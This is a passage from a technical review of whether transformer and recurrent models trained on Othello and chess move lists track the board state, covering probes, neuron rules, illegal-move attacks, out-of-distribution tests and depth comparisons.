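In the sixth layer, such trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons (45 per cent). The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the trees' predictions replaced these neurons' outputs, one layer after another. Deleting the same neurons sharply reduced its accuracy, so the trees capture something its predictions depend on.

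A finer-grained experiment tested whether neurons do what their trees describe. For each of the 60 playable squares, the researchers chose two patterns that make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They switched off the neurons matched to one pattern, then compared the effect in positions where only that pattern made the move legal with the effect in positions where only the other did.

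| Effect on the probability of the legal move | Matched pattern | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, all 60 squares (percentage points) | 5.7 | 3.1 |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares (% of cases) | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| Falls below 1% of its original value, 48 squares away from the centre (% of cases) | 7.7 | 0.8 |

The effect was two to ten times as large for the matched pattern, depending on the measure. Even with that pattern, the move kept at least a tenth of its original probability in 71 per cent of cases across all squares. Singh and colleagues conclude that the model can also predict these moves in ways their trees don't capture.

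These results explain less about how the model builds the board than one would expect from the numbers, because the readable neurons are concentrated in the sixth and seventh layers, which mainly turn a nearly finished board into legal moves. The trees fit the first five layers less well, and those layers do most of the computation of colours. The authors describe these layers as building a distributed representation, and they count Maar's copying circuit among the mechanisms their method does not cover.

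They also checked whether the model keeps a second copy of the board. After the sixth layer, an ordinary probe classified 99.4 per cent of squares correctly. When they removed the directions the probe used and trained a new one, it scored 33 per cent. This suggests there is no other linear copy, though the figure is suspiciously low, because a probe that always predicted "empty" would do better.

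### Whether the model represents changes as well as boards

Tracking a state involves computing how each move changes it. Nanda and colleagues had shown that a probe can read which discs the latest move flipped, and Maar's results suggest that attention heads use this information. Cao and colleagues tested more directly whether the model's internal board changes as the rules require.

They collected 1,000 positions in which the move played flipped exactly one disc. For each, they chose another legal move by the same player that left that disc alone, and compared the probe's readings after the two moves. The log-odds of "mine" versus "yours" shifted by 13.98, which changes the odds by a factor of about a million. The two game records were identical except for the last move, so that move must have caused the difference. The test covers only single flips on moves 10 to 34, and it doesn't separate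 discs with a long history of flips from those with a short one.

Cao and colleagues also gave the model illegal moves, which were absent from its training data. They replaced one move in a legal game with an illegal one and trained linear probes on the model's vector at that move. On new games, one probe classified moves as legal or illegal with 89 per cent accuracy. A second probe, which also had to identify the broken rule, was 78 per cent accurate. It was least accurate on moves to occupied squares, even though occupancy is the easiest part of the board to compute.

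A simpler detector, which needed no labelled examples, measures the distance between the vectors for consecutive moves and treats unusually short distances as suspicious. Given one illegal and one legal move, it ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Recoding the vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each vector with a small number of active features, raised this to 75 per cent. Without recoding, the detector scored 76 per cent on illegal moves to empty squares that enclosed no opposing discs, but only 60 per cent on moves to occupied squares.

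Moves to occupied squares change the board least, since they neither flip nor add a disc, yet they aren't the easiest illegal moves to detect. So the shorter step after an illegal move probably doesn't just reflect a smaller change to the board. Local rules might explain this. A rule like the one for A4 depends on the latest move and on whether nearby squares are occupied, but not on whether the move was legal. An occupied square usually has occupied neighbours, so an illegal move there could activate the same rules as a legal one. Cao and colleagues make no causal claims, and testing this idea would require looking at which neurons fire.

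Their figure of 7.1 per cent for illegal moves at move 58 is, according to the paper's appendix, the chance of at least one illegal move by that point in the game. This chance would rise through a game even if the risk at each move stayed constant at roughly 0.13 per cent, so the increase is not evidence that the model loses track of the board late in a game. When the model played 1,000 games against itself, choosing moves at random according to its own probabilities, 885 were legal throughout.

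### Whether local rules amount to tracking

An exact parallel method can look like a collection of local checks, as the circuits for adding long numbers do. The A4 rule therefore doesn't prove that OthelloGPT only imitates the result without tracking the board.

A commenter on the post by Lin and colleagues counts a set of such local rules as an algorithm if a short description generates all of them. The criterion is adapted from circuit complexity, which studies families of circuits with one circuit for each input size. The circuits in a family can be unrelated, but theorists call the family uniform if one program can generate them all. The neurons for legal moves come close to meeting the commenter's criterion, since one sentence about an empty square and a line of discs generates all 1,036 patterns.

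For colours, the failure to find shifted copies of the A4 rule is weak evidence against a short description. Shifting a line sideways changes its distance from the corners and may move it away from the centre squares, so the best rule for the new line could differ. Rotations and reflections are a fairer test because they preserve the structure of the game. They map the line from A4 to seven other lines, and a systematic method should have an equivalent rule for each.

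It is unclear whether eight layers could do any better. One commenter tried to imagine programming the network's weights by hand and found no obvious way to make the computation more systematic. Even a rule that applied anywhere on the board would have to run separately at each location within the same pass, so it might need as many neurons as a set of location-specific rules. Someone replied that OthelloGPT is plausibly "somewhat close to optimal" for its architecture, with rules that promote or suppress information and attention that combines it across moves. These are informal judgements by people who know the model well, and nobody in the thread offers a proof.

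The thread also includes two proposed experiments. One is to train a narrower network on a smaller and more varied set of games, in the hope that it will eventually switch from memorised rules to a general method that researchers can identify. The other is to give a transformer an image of the board. A participant expects this model to learn an exact procedure for finding legal moves, because it wouldn't have to reconstruct the board from the moves. If it still relied on approximate rules, lack of depth would not be the reason.

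OthelloGPT's errors could be better evidence than the form of its rules for whether it sums approximate rules or uses an exact method. If it sums approximate rules, the right answer depends on a majority of them being right, and the probe's confidence should shrink as more of them misfire together. With an exact method, each misfire would trigger a specific correction, however many others occurred with it. The seven misfires of the A4 rule can't distinguish these possibilities, because the final answer was right every time and each misfire involved one or two discs.

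Researchers could use the known circuits to find harder test cases. They would look for legal games in which a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied, but flips discs only along other lines. From these, they would select games in which the neighbouring rules also misfire and the disc on C4 has flipped several times within the last ten moves, so that the copied colours conflict too. An approximate method should start to fail on these games, at squares that researchers can predict from its rules. If the model computed all these boards correctly, its rules and corrections would probably combine into something much closer to an exact algorithm.

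## Tests on unusual and long games

Chess models trained on lists of moves can play more than 99.7 per cent legal moves in ordinary games, yet make an illegal move in almost every game against an opponent that searches for their weak points. A network with too few layers to track the board would probably make such errors, but illegal moves can also have other causes.

A model may fail on an unusual or long game even if it has enough layers. The board position may be so unlike those in training that the model's rules give wrong answers. The game may be longer than any in training, so that the network receives signals about position in the sequence that it never learned to use. Or the network may work out the board correctly but misjudge which moves are legal. Tests on unusual games usually don't separate these three causes from too little depth.

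### An opponent that searches for illegal replies

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess models, each with 12 layers and 86 million parameters, on games in source-target notation. They used six collections of games. Three contained random legal games, up to ten million per collection, and three contained games by people or chess programs, the largest being 16 million human games from Lichess. For each collection, they trained a next-token model, which learns in the usual way to predict the next entry in the record, and another model that learns to spread its probability evenly over the legal options. They also trained a second version of each model together with a linear probe for the board.

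On new games of the same kind, models trained on the three largest collections chose legal moves 99.75 to 99.98 per cent of the time. To look for hidden errors, Balogh and Jelasity had a program play against each model. Each game began with ten plies from a training game, then the program played White, making only legal moves, and the model played Black. The program succeeded if the model's most probable reply was illegal or if the model wrongly predicted that the game was over.

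The strongest attack looks one move ahead. For each legal move, the program finds the highest probability the model would give to any illegal reply, then plays the move for which this probability is greatest. The table compares this attack with four simpler ways of choosing White's moves, showing the percentage of games in which each succeeded against next-token models. Approximate values are calculated from the published differences.

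| How the program chose White's moves | Model trained on 10 million random games | Lichess model, ordinary opening | Lichess model, 60 random opening plies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of an illegal reply | 97.2 | about 38 | 86.4 |
| At random | 67.3 | 10.7 | 49.5 |
| Largest error in the probed board | 54.1 | about 6 | 24.5 |
| Least probable move according to the model | 51.6 | about 7 | 37.4 |
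| Most probable legal move according to the model | 17.2 | 28.7 | 35.1 |

Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it never outputs an illegal move when given a legal game. None of the 24 models is sound, because the attacks found counterexamples for each one.

The 97.2 per cent is a share of games, not moves, and it comes from a long search. These games lasted about 51 plies after the opening, so the program made about 26 moves. It had roughly 30 legal moves to choose from each time, so it examined nearly 800 positions per game. In ordinary games, 0.14 per cent of this model's moves are illegal, so we would expect about one illegal reply in 800 ordinary positions. The comparison is rough because the positions examined in one game share most of their history, but it shows that the attack could succeed in most games by finding rare errors, even if the model generally keeps track of the board.

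Balogh and Jelasity argue that the attack finds whole regions of weakness rather than isolated errors. The attack still succeeded in 95.8 per cent of games when the model chose at random among its four most probable options at each step. Rare errors may well cluster in such regions, so this result doesn't conflict with the rough calculation.

### Mistakes about the end of the game

About half of the successes against the random-game model were false predictions that the game had ended, rather than illegal moves. The strongest attack caused a false prediction of this kind in 50.2 per cent of games and an illegal move in 44.5 per cent.

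Every game in this model's training data ended under the rules, by checkmate, stalemate, repetition or lack of material. Even without an attack, the model correctly identified the end of only 68 per cent of new games that finished in checkmate or stalemate. Recognising checkmate means ruling out every possible reply, and recognising a repetition means comparing the position with earlier ones, so a model could track every piece correctly and still get both wrong.

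About 70 per cent of the human Lichess games ended before the rules required it, usually just after a serious mistake. When the program played White using the legal moves the Lichess model rated most likely, it succeeded in 28.7 per cent of games, and false endings accounted for 21.2 of those percentage points. In these cases, the model may simply have been predicting that a player would resign.

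### Sixty random plies

Balogh and Jelasity found that the Lichess model, which looks fairly robust after an ordinary opening, is much less so after random legal moves. The strongest attack succeeded in 66.7 per cent of games after 20 random plies, 78.5 per cent after 40 and 86.4 per cent after 60. The last figure is 48 points higher than for ordinary openings. The researchers suggest that the model usually looks robust because it predicts good moves, which keep its games close to those it was trained on.

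Imitation of weak players can't fully explain this. It partly explained why random openings lowered the win rate of Karvonen's chess model, but even weak players on Lichess make only legal moves. At most, imitation could explain some false endings, since players often resign from bad positions.

Longer random openings make the position stranger, but they also lengthen the record and give some pieces a longer chain of moves. Either unfamiliar positions or too little depth could therefore explain the rising failure rate. The random-game model has the same 12 layers, and it replies legally 99.86 per cent of the time in games that average 97 plies of random moves. Sixty random plies are therefore not too many for a network of this depth. The Lichess model more likely fails mainly because it had never seen such games.

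### The collapse after ply 150

Balogh and Jelasity left games longer than 150 plies out of the training data. Many models, especially those trained on large collections to predict all legal moves, fail suddenly once a game passes that length. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that these models don't use an internal board independent of the game's length.

Another explanation is how the network represents the order of its inputs. These models follow the design of GPT-2, which adds a learned vector, called a position embedding, to the input at each place in the sequence. Training adjusts the vector for a place only if some training game reaches that place. Each ply takes two places, or three if a pawn promotes, so training on games of at most 150 plies leaves nearly all the vectors beyond about place 300 untrained. Past that point, the network receives a meaningless signal about which moves are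 recent. An otherwise perfect method of tracking the board could fail if it relied on that signal.

Balogh and Jelasity also trained 24 models with the LLaMA design, which uses rotary embeddings instead of a separate vector for each place. These embeddings encode the distance between two places by rotating the vectors that attention compares. The models could play legal moves beyond ply 150, especially if they had learned to predict all legal moves, and Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the embeddings are the reason. But the models showed a strong bias towards the training length, and they made more mistakes before reaching it. The filter on the training data may be one source of this bias, since every training game that reached ply 150 ended there.

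If the cause were a lack of depth, errors should instead increase as pieces accumulate longer chains of moves, at a point that varies from game to game. A sudden failure exactly where the training data stop is better evidence of a problem with position or length than of a lack of depth.

The collapse also distorts comparisons between models. Random moves by White made the Lichess next-token model fail in 10.7 per cent of games, but the Lichess model trained to predict all legal moves failed in 91.4 per cent. In the published breakdown, illegal moves and false endings account for only about 17 of those 91 points. These games lasted 132 plies on average after a ten-ply opening, so most of the remaining failures probably occurred around ply 150. Games against the next-token model lasted only 50 plies, which gave it far fewer chances to fail. They were probably shorter because a model that imitates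 competent players soon checkmates a random opponent.

### Whether the board was wrong

One attack directly tests whether an inaccurate internal board leads to illegal moves. White plays whichever legal move makes the probe's reading of the board least accurate. This increased the probe's errors, but the models in the table made fewer mistakes than they did against random moves. If those models chose their moves from the board that the probe reads, this attack should have been more effective.

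When the attack forced an illegal move, the probed board would have allowed that move in only 14.4 per cent of cases for the random-game model and 19.3 per cent for the Lichess model. For the versions trained together with a probe, the figures were 5.1 and 2.3 per cent. The paper describes this ratio in two opposite ways, but only this reading fits its conclusion. An illegal move therefore does not prove that the network has lost the board. The figures also do not show that the whole probed board was right, since a board with an error elsewhere could still rule out the move.

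The models trained with a probe give stronger evidence. On new games like those in training, their probes read 100.00 per cent of squares correctly, rounded to two decimal places, for both the largest random collection and the Lichess collection. Boards therefore had at most 0.0032 wrong squares on average, so at least 99.7 per cent of them were entirely correct. This shows that twelve layers are enough to work out nearly every board in ordinary games of up to 150 plies, even in the notation that is hard according to theory. But the strongest attack succeeded against the random-game model trained with a probe in 97.6 per cent of games, about as often as against the one trained without a probe.

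Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the probed board has little influence on the predicted move. They also calculated the gradient for both the move prediction and the probe, which is the direction in which a small change to the network's vector would increase the prediction's error fastest. The two gradients were almost at right angles in every model, with an average cosine similarity of at most 0.034, where 1 would mean the same direction. Small changes that affect one prediction would therefore hardly affect the other.

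These findings seem to contradict the Othello experiments, in which editing one disc in the model's internal board changed its predicted moves to match. *MetaOthello* reports the same effect in models trained on two sets of rules, using edits at all eight layers. But the studies differ in game, layer and method. The game probably does not explain the different results, because Karvonen's edits also changed the moves of chess models.

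The layer is probably more important. Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, after which the network just converts its vector into probabilities for the next token. In Othello, editing either of the last two layers alone had almost no effect, although probes read the board accurately there. A network could use the board in its middle layers to choose a move, then store the board and the move in separate directions by the last layer. The gradients would then be at right angles even though the move depended on the board. Training with a probe on the last layer also does not push the network to finish computing the board any earlier, and a board finished in the last layer comes too late to affect the choice of move.

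The methods also measure different things. An edit changes the internal board while the game record stays the same, so any change in the predicted move must come from the edit. The attacks change the game record, which affects many things in the network at once. Gradients describe only very small changes, and positive and negative similarities can cancel when averaged.

The type of probe may matter too. Balogh and Jelasity labelled pieces black or white, which is harder for a linear probe than mine/yours coding. Their separately trained probes read 95.5 per cent of squares correctly in the random-game model and 97.0 per cent in the Lichess model, compared with over 99 per cent for Karvonen's probes. The accuracy of Balogh and Jelasity's probes on pieces also fell as games went on, though the many empty squares kept overall accuracy high. This fall doesn't show that 12 layers are too few to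 keep track of long games, because networks of the same depth give nearly perfect readings when they are trained together with the probe.

### Which rules the models break

Toshniwal and colleagues trained 12-layer models on plain source-target notation and classified the illegal destinations the models predicted for the next piece to move. The table gives the number of errors of each kind in 1,000 positions.

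| Training games | Impossible for that type of piece | Path blocked by another piece | Own king left in check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 168 | 48 | 40 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 30 | 25 |
| 200,000 | 1 | 10 | 12 |

The first kind of error suggests that the model has lost track of which piece stands on the starting square. It almost disappears with enough training data. If the network had too little depth, this error should persist, because finding a piece's type can require a long chain of look-ups, whereas a single look-up shows whether a square is occupied. Errors involving blocked paths and checks could occur even with a correct board, because the network must combine information about several squares to avoid them.

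Toshniwal and colleagues also tested the model on pieces that could legally move but did not move in the actual game. With 200,000 training games, errors about the type of piece rose only from 1 to 4. Errors involving blocked paths rose from 10 to 26, and those that left the king in check rose from 12 to 49. Part of this increase occurred because kings came up more often in the second test, and king moves are easy to get wrong. Still, unfamiliar moves mainly made it harder for the model to apply the rules and had little effect on how well it tracked pieces.

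Balogh and Jelasity found a similar pattern when they attacked chess models. They regard only two kinds of error, moving from an empty square and moving the opponent's piece, as clear signs that the model has the board wrong. Other errors were always among the most common. In some, the model chose a piece that could not move, perhaps because it was blocked or had to protect the king. In others, it jumped over pieces, castled illegally or moved its king next to the other king. Their strongest attack produced a larger share of errors about the rules than the other attacks.

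### Unusual positions without any tracking

A model that receives the board as input doesn't have to track it, so its mistakes on unusual positions show how much unfamiliarity alone can hurt its play. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained such a model with about 270 million parameters. Its input is a line of text that describes the position, including castling rights, any en passant capture and the side to move. It learned from more than 500 million positions to predict the move that the chess program Stockfish rated best.

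The researchers removed from the training data all positions that players can reach only by promoting a pawn, such as those with three white queens. They then tested the model on such positions, on starting positions with the back-rank pieces in a different order, and on artificial boards with up to 15 white knights. They never restricted the model's choice to legal moves.

| Positions | Legal moves (%) |
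|---|---|
| Familiar positions and puzzles | 100 |
| Puzzles with unusual sets of pieces | 99.6 |
| More pieces of one type than usual | 97.2 |
| Two bishops on squares of the same colour | 97.6 |
| Shuffled back rank, under the rules of Chess960 | 96.45 |
| Other shuffled back ranks | 97.0 |
| Two to four rooks and three to 15 knights | 90.2 |

The model's only illegal moves in the unusual puzzles were four attempts to move a pinned piece, which would have exposed its own king. Pinned pieces appeared in 342 of these puzzles. Models that read lists of moves make similar errors involving checks, but this network received the exact board as input.

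Small error rates per move also add up over a game. In complete games of Chess960, which start with a shuffled back rank, Mészáros and colleagues found that 99.36 per cent of the model's moves were legal. At that rate, and with independent errors, the model would make at least one illegal move in about 25 per cent of games over 45 replies, enough to get from ply 60 to ply 150. If 97 per cent of its moves were legal, the figure would be about 75 per cent. Random moves defeated the Lichess model in 49.5 per cent of games after 60 random plies, which is between these two figures. The comparison is loose, because the models differ in size and training data, and a model that predicts only moves can't wrongly predict that the game is over. But unfamiliar positions alone could cause failures on this scale, even if the Lichess model always tracked the board correctly.

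### Othello games that lead to the same board

Researchers cannot use standard Othello to test a model on games longer than those it was trained on, because the training data already contain games of the full 60 moves. They can only make the games more unusual or examine the model's predictions more closely.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that counting legal next moves is a weak test. They give the example of Connect Four, in which players drop discs into seven columns. If each column could hold 1,000 discs, a model that picked columns at random would almost always make a legal move, even if it had no information about the board. Different boards may also allow the same next move and differ only in which longer sequences of moves are legal.

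They therefore test sequences of moves in two ways. The compression test checks whether the model accepts the same continuations after two openings that lead to the same board. The distinction test uses openings that lead to different boards and checks whether the model accepts the continuations that are legal on one board but not on the other. The model counts as accepting a continuation if it gives every move in the sequence a probability above a chosen threshold.

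Vafa and colleagues applied both tests to the two eight-layer models that Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained. The model trained on random games did well. The one trained on championship games did badly. When two openings led to the same board, it usually treated them differently. It was also the model that failed when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal ones. The difference between the models must come from their training data rather than their depth, as with their probe results.

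The tests do not show that the championship model had the wrong board. The model gives low probability to legal moves that strong players avoid, so a minimum probability threshold can exclude them. The order of moves in an opening may also indicate a player's style, which could lead the model to predict different continuations from the same board.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar effect of training data in models that predict taxi routes through Manhattan, one turn at a time. Two of these models had 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, but one was trained on near-shortest routes and the other on random walks. When the researchers replaced about one turn in ten with the legal turn to which the model gave the lowest probability, 4 per cent of the first model's routes remained valid, compared with 100 per cent of the second's. The random walks provided about three times as many training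 sequences, so quantity may have helped as well as variety, but depth can't explain the difference because both models had the same number of layers.

Even the model trained on random walks scored only 0.50 out of 1 on the compression test, although a linear probe identified its current intersection correctly 99 per cent of the time. An accurate probe therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will make the same predictions whenever it is in the same state.

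### When a second set of rules disappears

*MetaOthello* describes a case where a board becomes harder to read even though the network has enough layers to compute it. One of its models learned both standard Othello and a variant called DelFlank. In DelFlank, a player can move to any square next to one of their own discs, and enclosed discs disappear instead of changing colour. On random DelFlank games, probes read the DelFlank board accurately.

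Some lists of moves are legal in both games but produce different boards. Such lists are very rare in random DelFlank play. By the study's estimate, about 19,500 of the 20 million DelFlank training games are legal under both sets of rules at move 5, about 19 at move 10, and at most one or so after move 12. On these lists, the layer-5 probe for the DelFlank board was only about 67 per cent accurate, while the probe for the standard board was about 99 per cent accurate.

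The model's bias towards the standard board was reasonable, because a list of moves that stays legal in both games for so long almost certainly comes from standard Othello. Pushing the second layer's activations towards DelFlank raised the accuracy of the DelFlank probe at layer 5 from 67.1 to 77.4 per cent. So at least part of the loss came from the model's early choice between the games, not from a limit on how many updates it could follow. An unusual game may likewise lead a model to apply the wrong learned pattern even if it has enough layers for the right one.

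DelFlank could also provide the long games that standard Othello lacks. Discs can disappear and make room for new ones, so a game can continue far beyond 60 moves, but the study stopped every game at 60.

### Where too little depth could still matter

More layers may help a network to apply the rules after it has worked out the board. Toshniwal and colleagues compared their 12-layer chess model with a 16-layer model of the same width, both trained on 200,000 games. For the piece that moved next in the actual game, 97.7 per cent of the 12-layer model's predictions were legal, as were 97.5 per cent of the 16-layer model's. For other pieces that could move, the deeper model made legal predictions 94.7 per cent of the time, against 91.9 for the shallower one. Most errors on those pieces involved blocked paths and checks, so the extra layers may have helped with such calculations. But each figure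 comes from only 1,000 positions, and with only one model of each size, we can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

The attacks on chess models don't test whether long chains of moves by one piece cause errors, because they select positions by probability or probe error, not by how often each piece has moved. Researchers could use the compression test to check this by pairing games of equal length that lead to the same board and legal moves. One piece would make many of the moves in one game, while several pieces would share them in the other. If the model got that piece's type wrong more often after the long chain, even when both kinds of game were equally common in training, the likely cause would be too little depth.

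## Controlled comparisons of depth and recurrence

On artificial shuffling tasks, transformers need more layers as sequences get longer, while one layer can be enough for a recurrent network. The difference is less clear in chess, where a six-layer transformer can learn to work out the complete state after almost every move of a human game. It fails in very long games, but so do recurrent networks.

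### Layers needed to follow a shuffle

A recurrent network carries a vector from each position to the next, so every layer can use its own output from the previous position. This avoids the restriction that makes a finished board available too late in a transformer. At move 30, the recurrent network can take the board it completed at move 29 and apply one update. The number of sequential steps grows with the number of moves, however few layers the network has.

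Merrill and colleagues compared a recurrent network with a transformer on A5, the hard group of 60 rearrangements of five objects. The networks read a list of rearrangements and, after each one, had to give the combined result so far. The researchers recorded the fewest layers each network needed to exceed 90 per cent accuracy as the lists got longer. The recurrent network needed only one layer at every length, but the transformer needed more layers as the lists grew.

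They repeated the test on two easier groups that also have 60 elements, so the number of possible answers stayed the same. One group is addition on a 60-hour clock, where order makes no difference. In the other, A4 × Z5, order matters, but constant-depth circuits can compute the result at any length. The transformer still needed more layers for longer lists in A4 × Z5, so a growing need for layers doesn't show that a task is as hard as A5.

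Merrill and colleagues suggest two explanations: transformers may be unable to carry out the constant-depth method, or training may fail to find it. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) supports the second by proving that an idealised transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem of this kind. But the construction uses eight layers for each basic counter, and A4 × Z5 breaks down into four counters, for a total of 32 layers. For short lists, merging neighbouring items in pairs could take fewer.

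Merrill and Sabharwal varied depth and width separately on the A5 task. They trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512, then six-layer transformers with widths from 128 to 1,024. If their logarithm is base 2, each doubling of the sequence length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their theorem. At that rate, a 24-layer model can handle sequences about 13 times as long as a 6-layer model can. Extra width helped much less, as their theory predicts. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) interprets these experiments as a sign that training may succeed on some tasks only if depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length.

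We can't apply the figure of 4.8 layers directly to board games, because a random element of A5 usually moves at least three of the five objects, while a chess move usually shifts one piece out of as many as 32.

### Two methods that language models learn

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) examined which methods transformers learn for such tasks. They trained language models on a million sequences, each consisting of 100 rearrangements of either three objects (S3) or five (S5). After each rearrangement, the model had to give the current order of the objects. Most of the experiments used Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers.

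Some models learned to merge in pairs, with each round doubling the stretch of the sequence covered. Others first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which takes only a few layers at any sequence length. This rules out half the possible orders, and these models then merged in pairs to find the right one among the rest.

Two kinds of evidence support this account. In deeper layers, linear probes could read the final order for longer sequences, and the share they read correctly rose roughly exponentially. The researchers also ran each model on a sequence with a different first rearrangement, then restored the original activations at one layer for all positions up to a chosen point. If this brought back the original answer, those positions still held information the model needed. The stretch at the start of the sequence that no longer mattered grew exponentially with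 depth, because the model had already moved its information to later positions. Step-by-step replay would have extended this stretch by only one position per layer.

Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step replay. They also did not find the constant-depth method that exists for three objects, in which a network counts swaps and rotations separately and combines the totals. Models that differed only in the order of their training data sometimes learned different methods, so finding one method in OthelloGPT would not show that every network of the same design uses it.

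Both kinds of model were almost perfect up to about the training length, and then their accuracy fell steeply. If each layer completed one round of merging, 12 layers could cover 4,096 rearrangements, so the limit near 100 would come from training. If each round took nearly two layers, depth alone would limit the network to about 100. A sharp drop in accuracy at a certain length therefore doesn't show whether training or depth is responsible.

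These results are also a reason to look again at Othello. In the eight-layer Othello model that Hazineh and colleagues trained, the probe's accuracy on individual squares rises most in the first layer. That doesn't look like pairwise merging, but accuracy on whole boards rises later. The table compares the share of boards that pairwise merging would complete in a 60-move game, at one round per layer, with the share that the probe would read exactly if its errors were independent.

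| After layer | Pairwise merging (% of boards) | Othello model, estimated (% of boards) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 13 | 15 |
| 4 | 27 | 33 |
| 5 | 53 | 56 |
| 6 | 100 | 73 |

The similarity may be a coincidence, since errors on the same board are probably not independent and many other methods could produce a similar curve. But it weakens the case against pairwise merging. With pairwise merging, almost every board up to move 16 would be exactly right at layer 4, and accuracy would be much lower after that. Exact-board accuracy by move number would therefore be a better test than either average.

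### How recurrent designs differ

A traditional recurrent network applies a non-linear function at every step, so it has to process a sequence one item at a time, which makes training slow. Newer designs use a linear update:

**h**ₜ = **A**ₜ**h**ₜ₋₁ + **B**ₜ**x**ₜ

Here **h** is the running state and **x** is the input. The matrix **A** determines how much of the old state to keep, and the matrix **B** determines what to add. Because matrices can be multiplied in pairs, a computer can process the whole sequence in parallel during training.

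**A** determines what such a network can track. If **A** is diagonal, each number in the state is multiplied separately, and the order of these multiplications doesn't matter. Merrill and colleagues prove that S4 and Mamba, two designs of this general type, are in TC0, like transformers. On A5, both needed more layers for longer lists, but never more than the transformer. When the researchers modified S4 so that each input could select a full matrix, one layer was enough.

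Gated DeltaNet shows how a small change to **A** can allow a network to track swaps. Its state is a table **S**, which it updates by

**S**ₜ = αₜ(**I** − βₜ**k**ₜ**k**ₜᵀ)**S**ₜ₋₁ + βₜ**k**ₜ**v**ₜᵀ

where **k** acts as an address, **v** is the new content, and α controls how quickly old content fades. With β = 1, the update erases what was stored at **k** and writes **v** in its place. With β = 2, it reverses the sign of the old content along **k**. If **k** points along the difference between two rows of the table, this reversal swaps the rows. The design can therefore carry out a swap in one step, but only if β may exceed 1, which gives **A** a negative eigenvalue.

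*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* tested this design on StateBench, a set of tasks in which a model tracks the values of several variables. In the easiest tasks, the values never change. Harder tasks assign new values, add to old ones, or swap the values of two variables. The researchers trained networks of 275 million parameters on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments. Transformers did not fully learn the swapping task even at the training lengths. Gated DeltaNet learned it, and the version with negative eigenvalues remained accurate up to roughly ten times the training length.

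The two chess notations correspond to different levels of this scale. The move g1f3 copies whatever stood on g1 to f3, as a program assigns one variable's value to another, and repeated copying can produce swaps. Nf3 directly specifies the new content of f3, like an assignment of a fixed value, but it does not directly specify the new content of the square the knight left.

### Four depths on ten million chess games

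In *Chess-World-Model*, Benjamin Walker and Terry Lyons compared transformers with three recurrent designs on chess. They trained each network on ten million human games from Lichess in source-target notation, with one token per ply. After every ply, the network had to output the complete state as 75 labels. Sixty-four labels give the contents of the squares, and seven give the side to move, castling rights and en passant. The last four encode the current move number and the number of plies since the last capture or pawn move.

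The researchers tested the networks on 10,000 new human games and 10,000 games of random legal moves. The random games were much longer, averaging about 328 plies compared with 69, so they also made a set of random games cut to the lengths of the human ones. The table shows the percentage of positions in which the transformer got all 75 labels right.

| Layers | Width | Human games | Random games cut to human length | Full random games |
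|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 128 | 26.7 | 12.4 | 2.6 |
| 2 | 256 | 74.4 | 39.1 | 8.6 |
| 4 | 384 | 99.9 | 92.5 | 59.5 |
| 6 | 512 | 99.96 | 97.4 | 72.9 |

The six-layer transformer was right at every ply in 99.6 per cent of the human games. About 17 per cent of the human test positions came after a sequence of moves that also began a training game, but its accuracy on the rest was still 99.95 per cent, so it wasn't just recalling openings. Unfamiliar moves can't explain the lower scores on random games, because every move in those games also occurs in the training data.

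These results show that six layers are enough for almost every position in ordinary human games, even in the notation that is hard in theory, and that four are nearly enough. This fits the trace-back account, in which most pieces have short chains of moves and a network can double the number of links it covers with each round. But *Chess-World-Model* does not break down accuracy by how often a piece has moved, so it doesn't show whether the networks trace pieces this way.

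### What changes along with depth

Each deeper transformer in the table is also wider, so the apparent effect of depth on accuracy may be partly an effect of width. The transformers range from 3.1 million to 36.7 million parameters. The recurrent designs grew in the same steps, so they can serve as a control. This table gives exact-state accuracy for all four designs on random games cut to human length.

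| Layers | Transformer | SLiCE | Mamba-3 | Gated DeltaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.4 | 19.4 | 26.5 | 23.7 |
| 2 | 39.1 | 74.7 | 81.6 | 88.4 |
| 4 | 92.5 | 94.4 | 97.5 | 98.1 |
| 6 | 97.4 | 96.6 | 99.0 | 98.7 |

Adding a second layer and doubling the width raised the transformer's accuracy by 27 percentage points and the recurrent networks' accuracy by 55 to 65. A recurrent layer can carry a state through any number of moves, so these networks should depend less on extra layers to follow a long game. Their large gains suggest that small networks of every type lack room to store and update a whole chess position. Some of the transformer's improvement probably has the same cause. Measuring the effect of depth alone would require keeping the width fixed, as Merrill and Sabharwal did for A5.

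The advantage of recurrence is largest at two layers and has almost disappeared by six, where the transformer beats SLiCE. Part of this advantage must come from something other than the ability to solve problems outside TC0. Walker and Lyons also trained a weaker version of each recurrent design, Mamba-2 and a diagonal SLiCE, whose diagonal updates limit them to TC0, like the transformer. With two layers, these reached 68.4 and 52.5 per cent on the same games, well above the transformer's 39.1. Perhaps a running state makes the rules easier to learn, even where it adds nothing that a transformer couldn't express.

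The order changed again at six layers, where the transformer did better than both diagonal designs, which scored 95.8 and 91.3 per cent. Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues did better than the full version by 0.15 percentage points. Differences this small could also depend on the random starting weights, because the study reports only one final network for each design and size, and its confidence intervals account only for the choice of test games.

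### Why every design fails in very long games

In full random games, the six-layer transformer's accuracy falls almost to zero. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct states at different stages of these games for the largest network of each design.

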